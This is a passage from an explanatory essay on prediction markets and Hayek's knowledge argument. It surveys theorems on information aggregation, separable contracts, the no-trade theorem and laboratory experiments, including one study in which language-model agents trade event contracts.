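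Conitzer did not think people could use these mechanisms as they stand, because the operator would need a prior over every possible state of the world and a way to turn a remark about the mood of a candidate's staff into a probability. He therefore suggested that people with inside knowledge report facts in ordinary language, and that experienced forecasters adjust the probability in a market after each report. A friend of the staff might say that they seem inspired, and a retired campaign manager could judge how much that matters. The friend would be paid for the resulting improvement in the market's forecast, and the campaign manager for the improvement from his own adjustments.

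### Conditions

The case for extending Hayek's argument to forecasts depends on the following conditions. Some apply to the market models, some to Conitzer's mechanisms, and some to both.

- People with relevant information know about the market, may trade in it and have enough money to do so.
- Everyone agrees on how the event will be settled, and the traders don't influence or care about the outcome apart from what they are paid.
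- Traders share a prior and know how reliable one another's information is, so they can interpret the price correctly.
- A single price can summarise the relevant information, as the average does in Grossman's model.
- Traders' attitudes to risk are of a kind that lets the price depend only on that summary.
- Noise traders, who trade for reasons other than information about the payoff, don't move the price in ways that others could mistake for news.
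- Each trader takes the price as given, or the rules reward her for revealing what she knows even when she could move it.
- Traders already have their information, or someone gives them a reason to collect it.
- The trading process actually reaches the equilibrium.

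## The case that forecasts pose a different problem

Even a prediction market that met all these conditions would serve a different purpose from Hayek's tin market. Users of tin respond to its price by buying more or less tin. Most people who read a forecast never trade the contract and look at its price only to learn about the event. Hayek's example explains how a price can guide buyers, so the claim that a price can also inform readers needs a separate argument.

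### Fish and shares

Dow and Gorton (1997), in *Stock Market Efficiency and Economic Efficiency*, illustrate the difference with a fishmonger whose prices change daily with the supply. A customer who finds the fish too expensive has beef for dinner instead. She compares the price with what the fish is worth to her and doesn't need to ask why the price rose. When every customer does this, the fish goes to the people who value it most. Dow and Gorton cite Hayek here and compare the fish market to an auction with private values.

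A share price has no such direct effect on investment. If a company's shares rise from 50 to 60, the company receives nothing, because investors are trading existing shares with one another. Its managers decide how much to invest, and they pay for most of it with retained profits, loans, bonds or later share issues. Dow and Gorton compare this to a fishmonger who tells his customers how much fish to buy.

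A manager can still learn from the share price. If it rises after she announces plans for a factory, traders may expect the factory to make money. But they may have heard that a rival is about to close, so she has to work out why the price rose before she can use it.

Some prices both give people evidence and affect what they do. When a new company sells its first shares, a low price can stop the project, much as a high price can stop someone from buying fish. If customers know different things about the quality of the fish, a buyer will judge its quality partly from the price before deciding whether to buy it.

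An event contract is more like an existing share than a fish. If the price of a contract on a dry June rises from 0.60 to 0.70, a reservoir manager might hold back more water. She would be using the price as evidence, which she could do even if she had read it in a newspaper and had no right to trade. But the canner has to pay the price of tin to use any. Only someone buying the contract as insurance, such as a farmer who fears a dry June, would treat its price the way the canner treats the price of tin.

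Dow and Gorton also concluded that if a price only conveys information, some other institution may convey it equally well. In their model of investment, a bank with its own loan officers can replace the stock market. For forecasts, the alternative might be a polling firm or a team of analysts. Hayek could say in 1945 that nobody had designed a substitute for the price system as a whole, but forecasters have always had alternatives to betting markets.

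### Where the communication theorems stop

Mount and Reiter's theorem is about information, but it assumes private values, as do the related results of Hurwicz and Jordan. Segal made the same assumption when he proved that procedures for reaching efficient outcomes must reveal prices. He wrote that it would be interesting to extend the analysis to cases in which one person's preferences depend on what others know. He concluded that prices are necessary for combining dispersed information about people's preferences, but a forecast has to combine information about an event.

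An example shows where the reasoning fails. Suppose Ann owns a field that is worth 6 to her as grazing. Ben wants to grow vegetables there, so the field is worth 12 to him if there is water underneath and 2 if there is none. Ann has drilled a test hole and knows whether there is water. Ben thinks the two cases are equally likely, so he values the field at 7 on average.

Suppose the oracle in Segal's verification problem proposes that Ben buy the field for 6.50. Ann accepts whether or not there is water, because 6.50 is more than the field is worth to her. Ben accepts because he expects to gain 0.50. But if there is no water, Ben ends up with a field worth 2 to him and 6 to Ann.

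With private values, each person knows what the good is worth to her, so by accepting she confirms that she wants nothing else she could afford. Ben, by accepting, confirms only that he likes the deal given what he knows. To restore the proof, the oracle would also have to announce whether there is water and let Ann confirm it, so the message would contain facts as well as prices and trades.

A mechanism that can handle every case, including those with private values, still needs at least *n*(*l* − 1) numbers. But a market that communicates only that many can no longer guarantee an efficient outcome.

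Rational expectations models fill this gap by assuming that Ben understands how prices relate to facts. If the price is always 8 when there is water and 4 when there is none, he can buy at 8 and refuse at 4. But Ann would also sell at 8 if there were no water, so her acceptance doesn't confirm the pattern, and Ben has to know it already.

A further difficulty is that Pareto efficiency is too easy to achieve with event contracts. Suppose traders care only about their average gain. Given their combined information, a rain contract is worth the same to each of them, so transferring it cannot help one trader without hurting another. Every allocation is therefore efficient, including the one in which nobody trades, which requires no communication. Proving that a market allocates contracts efficiently would not establish whether a price of 0.60 was a good forecast.

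The problem of getting honest reports extends beyond the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) showed that when people's private information has several parts and affects what an outcome is worth to others, a mechanism can be both efficient and incentive compatible only in special cases, such as private values.

Suppose only Ann knows whether the grazing is worth 4 or 6 to her. Her information then has two parts, this value and whether there is water. A referee asks for her report and transfers the field to Ben only if she says there is water. If he pays her more than the grazing is worth to her, she will report water even when there is none, and if he pays her less, she will deny that there is any. He therefore has to pay exactly what the grazing is worth to her, but he has only her word for that. If it is worth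 4, she will say 6 and report water whether or not there is any, so that she can sell the field for 6.

This result counts less against prediction markets than it first appears, because the referee's payment depends only on what people report. If he could wait until Ben had dug a well, he could fine Ann for a false report. Payments for forecasts can wait until the outcome is known, as they do in Conitzer's mechanisms.

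### Using a fact and betting on it

Much of the local knowledge Hayek described is useful to its owner even if she never bets on it. Suppose a machine operator knows that her press jams unless she thumps the casing in a particular spot. She thumps it, the press makes more parts, and the extra supply lowers their price very slightly. She doesn't need an opinion about that price, and the trick would work just as well if every other factory knew it.

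Suppose a mail carrier notices a surprising number of yard signs for one candidate along her route. The signs don't help her deliver the mail, so to profit from what she knows she has to bet. Say the contract on the candidate trades at 0.60 and she reasonably estimates from the signs that it is worth 0.62. If she buys 100 contracts, she stakes $60 to gain $2 on average, and a fee of one cent per contract would take half of that gain. She also has a 38% chance of losing her whole stake. A cautious person would bet little or nothing, and the price would hardly move.

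Her estimate of 0.62 also assumes that the price of 0.60 correctly reflected everything except the signs. If the candidate's fans had already pushed the price five cents too high, she ought to sell despite the signs she counted. She may not know whether they did, and she can't tell whether the price already reflects the signs. Someone who delivers newspapers on the same streets may have bet on them last week, in which case she would be paying 0.60 for a 60% chance. Economists have developed this worry into a theorem about when rational people would refuse to trade at all.

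The contrast is less sharp for some of Hayek's other examples. His shipper profits from half-empty steamers only while few people know about them, and she too faces costs and risks. But when she acts on what she knows, cargo reaches its destination, which is useful even if freight prices stay the same, whereas nobody else learns anything from the mail carrier's bet unless it moves the price.

Defenders of prediction markets reply that every institution faces such barriers, so markets should be judged against the alternatives. A junior employee may keep quiet in a meeting, and a voter may hang up on a pollster. The market may not need the mail carrier, because a local organiser who has talked to half the town might be confident enough to bet thousands of dollars. Other traders can then combine the new price with what they know and trade in turn.

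This reply is reasonable, but it defends a weaker claim because it drops the idea that a market will draw in countless small facts simply because people hold them. Whether markets do better than other methods then has to be settled by evidence. Polls avoid some of the mail carrier's difficulties. A pollster could learn how popular the candidate is by asking her neighbours how they plan to vote, and none of them would have to stake $60 or guess what other people already knew.

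### Entrepreneurs and bettors

Some followers of Mises, drawing partly on the American economist Frank Knight, see a difference in kind between running a business and betting on an event. According to Mises Daily, a publication of the Mises Institute, Knight used "judgment" for what people must rely on when they don't even know the range of possible outcomes. He thought the role of entrepreneurs was to exercise this judgment, particularly when buying labour and equipment for a new venture.

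An event contract requires somebody to define the outcomes in advance. No exchange could have listed a contract on sales of instant cameras before an entrepreneur had thought of the camera. Traders may find new evidence about a listed question, but Kirzner's point about questions that nobody has thought to ask limits how far Hayek's claim about discovery can extend to forecasts.

Mises also distinguished two kinds of probability. Class probability concerns frequencies and belongs mainly to the natural sciences, while case probability belongs to the study of human action. A study guide in Mises Daily infers that giving Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of becoming president is meaningless, because each election is unique. If that were right, a price of 0.70 could not be a good or bad estimate of that chance.

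Mises Wire's *The Mistaken Identity of Prediction Markets* applies these ideas to Kalshi and Polymarket. It rejects the claim, which it attributes to Kalshi's founder, that all financial assets are really prediction products. Following the economist Murray Rothbard, it argues that entrepreneurs deal with uncertainty that already exists, whereas bettors create new uncertainty for its own sake. A farmer who plants wheat faces the weather whether or not anyone trades on it, but two strangers who bet on an election each take on a risk that neither had before. The article adds that speculation in shares and commodities helps determine what firms produce, while betting odds can influence the economy only as outside data.

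The article makes exceptions for contracts on market prices, which businesses can use for hedging, and for contracts on insurable events such as the weather. It treats all others as wagers. This distinction is hard to defend, because a rain contract between two speculators who own no crops creates as much new risk as a bet on an election, and an exporter who fears a new tariff may already bear the risk of an election result.

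Calling something a wager also doesn't show that its price is a poor forecast. According to an article the Mises Institute published in 2004, horses at odds of 2 to 1 tend to win about a third of the time. The article instead criticized forecasting games that use play money for having no real stakes, the same criticism Mises had made when he mocked socialists for wanting people to "play market as children play war, railroad, or school".

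In the spring of 2004, the real-money exchange Tradesports put George W. Bush's chance of re-election at 60%, while the play-money site NewsFutures put it at 49%. If both had used real money, a trader could have bought "Bush loses" for $40 on Tradesports and "Bush wins" for $49 on NewsFutures. She would have paid $89 for a certain $100, and traders like her would have closed the gap without having an opinion about the election. Bush won, but we can hardly tell from one result whether 60% or 49% was the better forecast.

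Other Austrians have no objection in principle. Krasnozhon and Levendis (2015), in *Mises and prediction markets*, describe a prediction market as a traditional market for forward-looking information that solves Hayek's knowledge problem. They urge Austrian economists to embrace it. Their view is easier to accept for questions that somebody has already defined, such as who will win an election, than for the discoveries that Kirzner and Knight had in mind.

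### Where the two sides part

Supporters and critics of the extension disagree about whether a single price can reflect everything traders know about an event, and about who will pay to gather information when anyone can read the price for free. Supporters treat a price of 0.60 as a 60% chance, while critics say it also depends on how rich and how cautious the traders are. Critics also ask which decisions the probability would improve, even if it is accurate.

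## Whether one price can hold everything traders know

Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. A contract pays 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Whichever side Ann sees, there is a 50% chance that Ben's coin differs, so the contract is worth 0.50 to her. The same reasoning applies to Ben. The price therefore stays at 0.50 and neither of them learns anything from it, although they would both know what the contract pays if they told each other what they saw.

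Both traders know that the price is wrong, because their two coins determine whether the contract pays 1 or 0, and the price is neither. They can't correct it the way informed traders are usually expected to, because neither knows whether it is too high or too low. The price stays wrong even though nobody in this market lies, makes a mistake or runs out of money.

### A contract that works

Now suppose the contract pays 1 only if both coins are heads. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2004) studies a form of trading simple enough for us to follow the price. In each round, every trader offers one contract for sale and bids what she thinks a contract is worth. The price is the average of the bids. Everyone sees it, works out what it implies and bids again.

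| Ann's coin | Ben's coin | Ann's first bid | Ben's first bid | First price | Second price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails | Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both coins are heads, the first price is 0.50, as in the other market. Here, though, only two bids of 0.50 can produce that price, so each trader learns that the other has heads, and both bid 1 in the next round. A first price of 0.25 means that someone has tails and the contract is worthless.

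John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis used a version of the coins-differ example in 1982. They studied two people who start with the same prior and take turns stating the probability of an event, each revising after hearing the other. As Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational dialogues*, they proved that such a conversation always ends with the two people agreeing. With the coins-differ contract, the two people agree on 50% from the start. So a price may stop moving because the traders agree, even though they have not pooled what they know.

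### Which contracts honest trading can settle

Feigenbaum and colleagues found the exact line between the two kinds of contract. Suppose each of *n* traders knows one fact, written *x*ᵢ = 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A contract is a weighted threshold function if there are fixed weights such that it pays 1 exactly when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ 1.

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the both-heads contract fits this description with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The coins-differ contract can't fit it. That contract pays when there is exactly one head, so each weight must be at least 1, but it doesn't pay when there are two, so the weights must also add up to less than 1, which is impossible.

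Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that if a contract's payoff is a weighted threshold function, its price reaches the right value whatever prior the traders share. For any other contract, some shared prior leaves the price stuck at 0.50.

Threshold contracts don't get stuck. If one did, every trader would value it at the same price, whichever answer she held. Each answer would then have to be as common among the remaining cases in which the contract pays as among those in which it doesn't, since otherwise the trader who held it would bid something else. The weighted sum would therefore have the same average in both groups. But it is at least 1 whenever the contract pays and below 1 whenever it doesn't, so the averages can't be equal.

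With *n* traders, the price of a threshold contract reaches the contract's true value within *n* rounds, because each new price gives everyone one more equation about the unknown facts. Some contracts can take at least *n*/2 rounds. Suppose four traders each hold one digit of two two-digit binary numbers, and the contract pays if the numbers' sum has three digits. Feigenbaum and colleagues constructed a prior under which the right-hand digits don't affect anyone's bid until the left-hand digits are known, so trading can take two rounds. With longer numbers, trading among 100 people can take 50 rounds.

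These results assume that everyone bids honestly, trades in every round and sees the price with unlimited precision, but real traders can bluff or wait.

### Separable contracts

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, let traders do whatever earned them the most and asked which contracts would still end up at the right price. His definition uses a finite list of possible states of the world. Let *X*(ω) be what the contract pays in state ω, and let Πᵢ(ω) be the states that trader *i* cannot rule out when ω is the true one. All the traders' information together identifies the state. The contract is non-separable if we can find a prior *P* and a number *v* such that:

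- *X*(ω) differs from *v* in at least one state that has a positive probability under *P*.
- *E*[*X* | Πᵢ(ω)] = *v* for every trader *i* and every state ω that has a positive probability under *P*.

If no such prior and number exist, the contract is separable. A contract is non-separable, then, if everyone could value it at the same price, whatever each had seen, and that price might still be wrong. For the coins-differ contract, fair coins and *v* = 0.50 meet both conditions.

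An equivalent test can be easier to apply. A contract passes if, for every *v*, we can give a score to each thing each trader might see so that the total score for what the traders actually see is positive whenever the contract is worth more than *v* and negative whenever it is worth less. For the coins-differ contract with *v* = 0.50, the totals for heads–tails and tails–heads would have to be positive, and those for heads–heads and tails–tails negative. This is impossible because the first two totals together contain the same four scores as the last two, so both pairs must have the same sum.

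Several useful kinds of contract are separable. They include contracts that pay in exactly one state, and contracts that pay the sum of the traders' numbers, or the lowest, highest or median of them. If two traders each know the value of a different half of a company, a contract that pays the company's total value is therefore separable. So is a contract that pays 1 if the total exceeds some amount.

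Ostrovsky studied two forms of trading. In one, traders take turns moving a price under Hanson's market scoring rule, with infinitely many turns in a fixed period. In the other, they send in orders alongside noise traders, and competing dealers set a price after seeing only the total of all orders. In both, if the contract is separable, the price converges to the true value in every equilibrium and for every prior. If the contract is non-separable, there is at least one prior and equilibrium for which the price doesn't converge to the true value.

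### Bluffing and delay

The both-heads contract is separable, but Ann may not want to reveal her coin immediately. Suppose the price starts at 0.25, and the operator pays $100 for each point by which a trader improves the quadratic score. Ann moves first, then Ben, then Ann again. Ann has tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. Ben assumes that any trade she makes reflects what she knows, and he infers nothing about her coin if she doesn't trade.

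| Ann's first move | Her total if Ben has heads | Her total if Ben has tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the price to 0 | $6.25 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Leaves it at 0.25 | $25.00 | $0 | $12.50 |
| Moves it to 0.50, as if she had heads | $81.25 | −$18.75 | $31.25 |

If she waits, Ben moves the price to 0.50 when he has heads, and she earns more by correcting a bigger error. If she bluffs and Ben believes her, he moves the price to 1 when he has heads. She then moves it to 0, and he loses $75.

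Ben would soon start to doubt her first move, and the bluff would then earn less. In an equilibrium, each trader knows how often the others would bluff or wait and allows for it. Earlier studies that Ostrovsky describes found that honest trading at the first opportunity can be an equilibrium when traders' signals are independent once the outcome is known, as with separate polls whose errors are unrelated. If the signals are instead independent before the outcome is known, like the two coins, honest trading typically isn't an equilibrium, and no equilibrium is guaranteed to settle the question within a finite number of rounds.

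Ostrovsky's proof explains why prices still reveal the truth in the end. Imagine a spectator who knows the traders' strategies but sees only the prices. A theorem in probability guarantees that her beliefs eventually settle. Suppose they settled while she still thought that the contract might be worth either 1 or 0. Because the contract is separable, at least one trader would have a chance of holding information that the price did not reflect. That trader could expect a profit of at least some fixed size from correcting the price in any late round. Meanwhile, the profit still to be made by waiting or misleading people would shrink towards zero as prices settled. The trader would therefore do better to correct the price, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

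Ostrovsky's result partly answers the worry that a trader who alone knows the outcome will bluff. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin argued in 1990 that prices stop being informative when an informed trader is big enough to move them. Ostrovsky replied that when one trader knows everything, every contract is separable, so the price must eventually reflect her information. He attributed their opposite conclusion to the details of their model.

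However, the theorem describes where the price ends up, not when a reader can rely on it. Someone who looks in June at a contract that settles in November may see a price distorted by a trader's bluff. Ostrovsky also studied markets with a finite number of rounds and noise traders. With one informed trader, the last price gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of rounds grows. With several, he had to assume away equilibria in which prices would be much closer to the truth if one trader withdrew, and he left open whether such equilibria exist.

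### What traders know about one another

All of these theorems assume that everyone knows what sort of thing everyone else might know. Ben doesn't know how Ann's coin landed, but he knows that she has looked at a different coin from his. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, show how much the results depend on this assumption.

Suppose a drug has a one in three chance of working, and otherwise fails for one of many possible reasons. One laboratory has ruled out reasons that accounted for a third of the probability, and another has ruled out reasons that accounted for the remaining third. Each laboratory alone puts the chance that the drug works at 50%, although their combined results prove that it does. If they announce these estimates and know that they ran different tests, both move to 100%. If each assumes that the other ran the same tests, both stay at 50%.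 If they think every possible degree of overlap equally likely, they settle at about 69%.

A prediction market doesn't remove this difficulty, because its price contains no more information than the traders' beliefs. The mail carrier who counts yard signs faces it when she wonders whether someone else has already bet based on those signs.

Traders may also be unsure of the odds. An ambiguity-averse person considers several probabilities plausible and judges each bet by the one that is worst for her. If she thinks the chance of an event is between 40% and 70%, she will buy only below 0.40 and sell only above 0.70. If all the traders are like her and the operator opens the market at 0.50 or 0.60, nobody trades and the price stays where it opened. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) proved that separable contracts can fail to aggregate information when some traders are ambiguity-averse, and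 that the opening price can then affect how much information the price reveals. Their experiment with prediction markets confirmed both effects. They also defined a narrower class of "strongly separable" contracts that avoid the problem.

### How many prices it takes

The coins-differ example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each coin came up heads 51% of the time, Ann would value the contract at 0.49 after seeing heads and at 0.51 after seeing tails, so an honest bid would reveal how her coin landed. Economists call a result generic if it holds except in such finely balanced cases. In 1979 Roy Radner proved that when there are finitely many possible signals, there is generically a rational expectations equilibrium whose prices reveal everything traders know.

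Radner's result shows that a revealing equilibrium exists, but not that trading will reach one. Even with fair coins, there is an equilibrium in which the price is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match, since anyone who saw a price of 1 would infer that the coins differed and not want to trade. But neither Ann nor Ben has a reason to push the price there. Unfair coins solve that problem only if traders can tell a price of 0.49 from one of 0.51, which a fee of a few cents or a single noise trader could prevent. Ostrovsky notes that under his scoring-rule trading, a generic prior makes even non-separable contracts reveal everything if no trader chooses moves at random, but he could not say what happens if some do.

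The number of prices matters when signals can take any value along a scale. As a single signal varies, the prices of two goods trace a curve on a flat page. The curve may cross itself, and at the crossing the same two prices correspond to two different signals. Shifting the curve slightly moves the crossing but doesn't remove it. With three prices the curve runs through space, where a small shift is enough to separate the two strands. Beth Allen proved in 1981 that prices generically reveal everything if there are enough of them relative to the number of dimensions in the signals. In 1982 James Jordan and Radner showed that when the number of prices equals the number of dimensions, there may be no rational expectations equilibrium, and small changes to the economy need not restore one.

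An event contract has only one price, while traders may hold dozens of separate pieces of evidence, so the price usually can't reveal them all. In Grossman's model, one price reflected three polls because only their average mattered. Likewise, a forecaster using an event contract needs only the probability that the pooled evidence supports. Having only one price is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know why the probability is 70%, or to combine the price with evidence of her own.

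### Plott and Sunder's markets

Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, tested whether people trading in a double auction would reach a revealing equilibrium that exists in theory. They drew one of three states at random to determine what an asset paid. They told half the traders one of the two states that had not occurred and told the other half the other, so together the traders had enough information to identify the true state.

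Suppose the asset pays 100, 200 or 600 in three equally likely states, and the true state is the middle one. Traders who have ruled out 100 expect 400, and those who have ruled out 600 expect 150. If everyone relies only on their own clue and the first group has enough cash, it will bid the price up to 400. If traders also learn from one another's bids, the price should come down to 200.

Plott and Sunder ran three series of markets. In theory, all three should have done equally well.

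| What people traded | What the asset paid | Did prices reflect the pooled clues? |
|---|---|---|
| One asset | The same to everyone | Yes |
| One asset | Different amounts to different traders | Hardly at all |
| A separate claim on each state | Different amounts to different traders | Yes |

The separate claims helped because the price of a single asset can be ambiguous. If the asset pays different people different amounts, a high price may mean a state that favours some traders or another state that favours others. When each state has its own claim, half of the traders know that the claim on a given false state is worthless and have a reason to sell it. Nobody can rule out the true state, so only its claim keeps its value.

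These results became the standard laboratory evidence that markets can pool information, but they have not held up well. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment under the original conditions. They concluded that rational expectations was very unlikely to describe such trading better than a model in which people rely on their own clues. They found strong evidence of pooling when they combined features of the original designs in a new way, and concluded that pooling is fragile. The same team's *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* lists eight other studies that found substantial mispricing in variants of the single-asset design that had been one of Plott and Sunder's successes.

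### Public and private information

In *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) measured how much of traders' information reached the price. They used data from 664 experimental markets in five studies where the experimenters had recorded exactly what each trader knew. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. As a rough illustration, if traders' private information together justified moving a price from 0.50 to 0.90, the price would have stopped below 0.70.

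That result is awkward for anyone who extends Hayek's argument to forecasts, because a market is supposed to add private information, while a newspaper can combine facts that everybody already knows. Still, the price captured some of the private information, though less than half, and a committee or a poll might capture less.

An experiment that Osipov and Osipov describe supports the same conclusion. Traders had to work out the order in which three genes activate one another. When each clue was private and traders could learn of the others only through prices, they failed to pool the clues in half of the cases. When the experimenters made all the clues public, either at once or gradually, the price always matched the probability that the clues supported. The traders could evidently use the clues once they saw them, but had trouble inferring them from prices.

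### AI agents as traders

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, used language models to test how the difficulty of that extraction affects the price. Three agents took turns trading with an automated market maker. They traded on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether a company's sales in a certain country would exceed a million. In three of the four designs, each agent knew a different one of these facts. In the hardest design, each knew two and was missing a different one. The contracts in all four designs were separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem fully rational traders should have done equally well with each.

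In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models. In April he ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. The table compares these three models with the four January teams that scored highest on a general index of AI ability. A market is a success if its last price was within 0.10 of the true value.

| The contract pays if | The actual facts | Successes, best January teams | Successes, April teams |
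|---|---|---|---|
| At least two answers are yes | Three yes | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| All three are yes | Two yes, one no | 86.8% | 100% |
| All three are yes | Three yes | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two are yes (each agent knows the others' facts) | Three yes | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The hardest contract is worth 0, but each agent sees two yeses and puts the chance that it is worth 1 at 50%, because the answer depends on her own fact, which she can't see. The first agent sets the price at 0.50. This shows that she didn't see two noes, because she would then have known that the contract was worthless. The second agent also sees two yeses and leaves the price alone. If the third agent's fact had been a no, the second would by now have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. So the third agent can infer that her own fact is a yes and move the price to 0. To do this, she has to learn from the second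 agent's inaction and trust that the second had learned from the first.

Few of the agents managed it, and more capable models mostly made a different mistake. In the hardest markets, 30.3% of the January teams' final prices were confidently wrong, meaning more than 0.90 away from the truth, and 37.6% were close to 0.50. In April only 10.4% were confidently wrong, but 66.0% were close to 0.50. A trader would prefer a price close to 0.50 to a confidently wrong one, but it is useless as a forecast. Galanis notes that people in similar puzzles rarely get beyond two steps of reasoning about what others know, so he doesn't treat the agents' failure as peculiar to machines.

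Some of the theory's predictions did better. Letting agents post public comments, telling them to plan ahead and extending trading from three rounds to nine had no detectable effect on accuracy, as the theorem implies, although the experiment could have missed a small effect of planning. The agents did hold back in public, where their comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes, and they were most guarded in the first round. But they became more open in rounds 3 and 6 even when trading would continue to round 9, and the agents who traded first and second did not open up on their own last turns. This looks more like a habit tied to certain rounds than the calculated delay that could have earned Ann $12.50.

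### Choosing the contract

Exchanges can avoid some of these failures by wording their contracts differently. Suppose each trader knows about one part of the economy, and the parts add up to the inflation rate. A contract that pays if inflation is above 3% is separable. A contract that pays if inflation is between 3.0% and 3.2% may not be, because evidence of higher prices in one sector can make it worth either more or less, depending on prices in the other sectors. The coins-differ contract has the same flaw, since it pays only if exactly one coin lands heads.

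The remedy is to list contracts on thresholds and subtract their prices. Suppose some traders know a lot about elections to the US House of Representatives and others about the Senate, and we want to estimate the chance that the Democrats will win exactly one of the two. The price of a contract on that event could get stuck at a level that doesn't reflect everything the traders know. An exchange can instead list one contract that pays if the Democrats win at least one chamber and another that pays if they win both. If these trade at 0.85 and 0.40, the difference gives a 45% chance that they will win exactly one.

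A complete set of contracts, with one for every combination of facts, would be safer still, and Plott and Sunder's results favour it. But 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, and few of those contracts would find a buyer. Ruberry (2013), in *Prediction Markets: Theory and Applications*, therefore looked for the simplest set of contracts that still gives an accurate forecast. The designer has to know roughly who knows what, and a small mistake can matter because, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, a slight change in traders' private information can make a separable contract non-separable. They also found that nearly all contracts aggregate traders' information if traders can buy further signals cheaply enough.

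The wording of the question matters less for many popular contracts than the coin example may suggest. Most evidence about who will win an election moves everyone's estimate in the same direction, whatever else they know. A good poll in Ohio, for example, raises a candidate's chances however she is doing in Arizona. For contracts like these, Page and Siemroth's result suggests that an operator would gain more by publishing whatever traders are willing to disclose than by rewording the question.

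## Who pays for the information in the price

Suppose a trader spends $500 on a poll and learns that a contract trading at 0.60 is worth 0.65. She has to buy 10,000 contracts at 0.60 to recover the $500, and the people who sell them to her will lose $500 in total on average. The theorems about pooling information assume that traders already know something, so they don't explain why anyone would pay for a poll or sell to someone who might have bought one.

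### A bet that both sides should refuse

Suppose Ann and Ben consider a bet in which Ben pays Ann $1 if June is dry and Ann pays Ben $1 if it is wet. June's weather depends on which of five pressure patterns has formed by May. Ann and Ben have the same records of past years, but Ann's instruments distinguish different patterns than Ben's do.

| Pattern | Dry Junes in 100 years | Wet Junes in 100 years | What Ann can tell | What Ben can tell |
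|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | A or B | A |
| B | 5 | 15 | A or B | B or C |
| C | 5 | 5 | C or D | B or C |
| D | 15 | 5 | C or D | D or E |
| E | 5 | 20 | E | D or E |

This year's pattern is C. Ann knows only that it is C or D. Junes with those patterns were dry 20 times and wet 10 times, so she puts the chance of a dry June at two thirds. Ben knows only that it is B or C, so he puts the chance of a wet June at two thirds. If each considers only this evidence, both take the bet, and each expects to gain about 33 cents.

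But each should also ask when the other would accept. Ben would refuse in pattern A, because he would recognise it and know that it usually brings a dry June. So if Ann could tell that the pattern was A or B and Ben still wanted to bet, it would have to be B, which is usually wet, and she would refuse. Ann would also refuse in pattern E, so if Ben could tell that the pattern was D or E and Ann wanted to bet, it would have to be D, which is usually dry, and he would refuse. This year Ann can tell that the pattern is C or D, and Ben would refuse in D. If he is willing to bet, the pattern must be C, and a dry June is no more likely than a wet one. Ben can work this out too. Neither expects to gain, so if they are even slightly risk-averse, they don't bet.

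The numbers come from Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), which used them to illustrate what economists now call the no-trade theorem. The theorem assumes that traders have already made every exchange of risks that would benefit them all, that none of them enjoys risk, and that they agree on how likely each piece of new evidence is given each outcome. Each trader then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make some trade (each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on), then nobody expects to gain from that trade, and strictly risk-averse traders don't make it. This holds whatever form the trading takes.

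The proof uses the agreements people could have made before the signals arrived. If some set of signals would make everyone want to trade, people could have agreed to make that trade whenever those signals came. That agreement would have benefited them all, but they had already made every agreement that would.

Wheat is different because people want it for different reasons. When the farmer with a cost of 3 agrees to sell at 6.50, a baker who values a tonne at 10 has no reason to be wary of her offer, and both gain. In a pure bet, one side gains only what the other loses. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

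Prices can still move in Milgrom and Stokey's model. When grain traders receive private reports halfway through the growing season, there is an equilibrium in which the change in price reveals all of their information even though nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey acknowledged the puzzle of how information gets into the price if informed people don't trade, and thought that only a model of how prices form could solve it. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that rational expectations sidesteps the puzzle by assuming every trader can calculate the equilibrium price. The objection is a particular problem for prediction markets, because their readers need an actual price and can't look up the one traders would have agreed on if they had traded.

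The theorem leaves room for trade between people who disagree. If Ann thinks a candidate is likely to win and Ben doesn't, and they haven't yet traded on this difference, they can bet on it. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) examines when even this kind of trade is ruled out. In one example, a contract is linked to the value of a new oil well. An expert with access to the well may not be able to tell how much oil it holds, but she will find out if there is none. If everyone knows this, traders cannot openly agree to disagree about what the contract is worth, however different their initial opinions. Galanis proved that, for this result, it is enough for some trader to be able to recognise the highest or the lowest possible value when it occurs.

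Galanis uses this to explain why an exchange might exclude an employee who always knows what a contract will pay. The danger is that nobody would trade with her and the market would produce no forecast, rather than that she would make a fortune. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose their money if a certain disaster strikes. They buy the bonds partly because no scientist can be sure years ahead that a hurricane is coming. However, Galanis's result requires traders' valuations to be common knowledge, and people on a large exchange seldom know who they are trading with.

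### When information costs money

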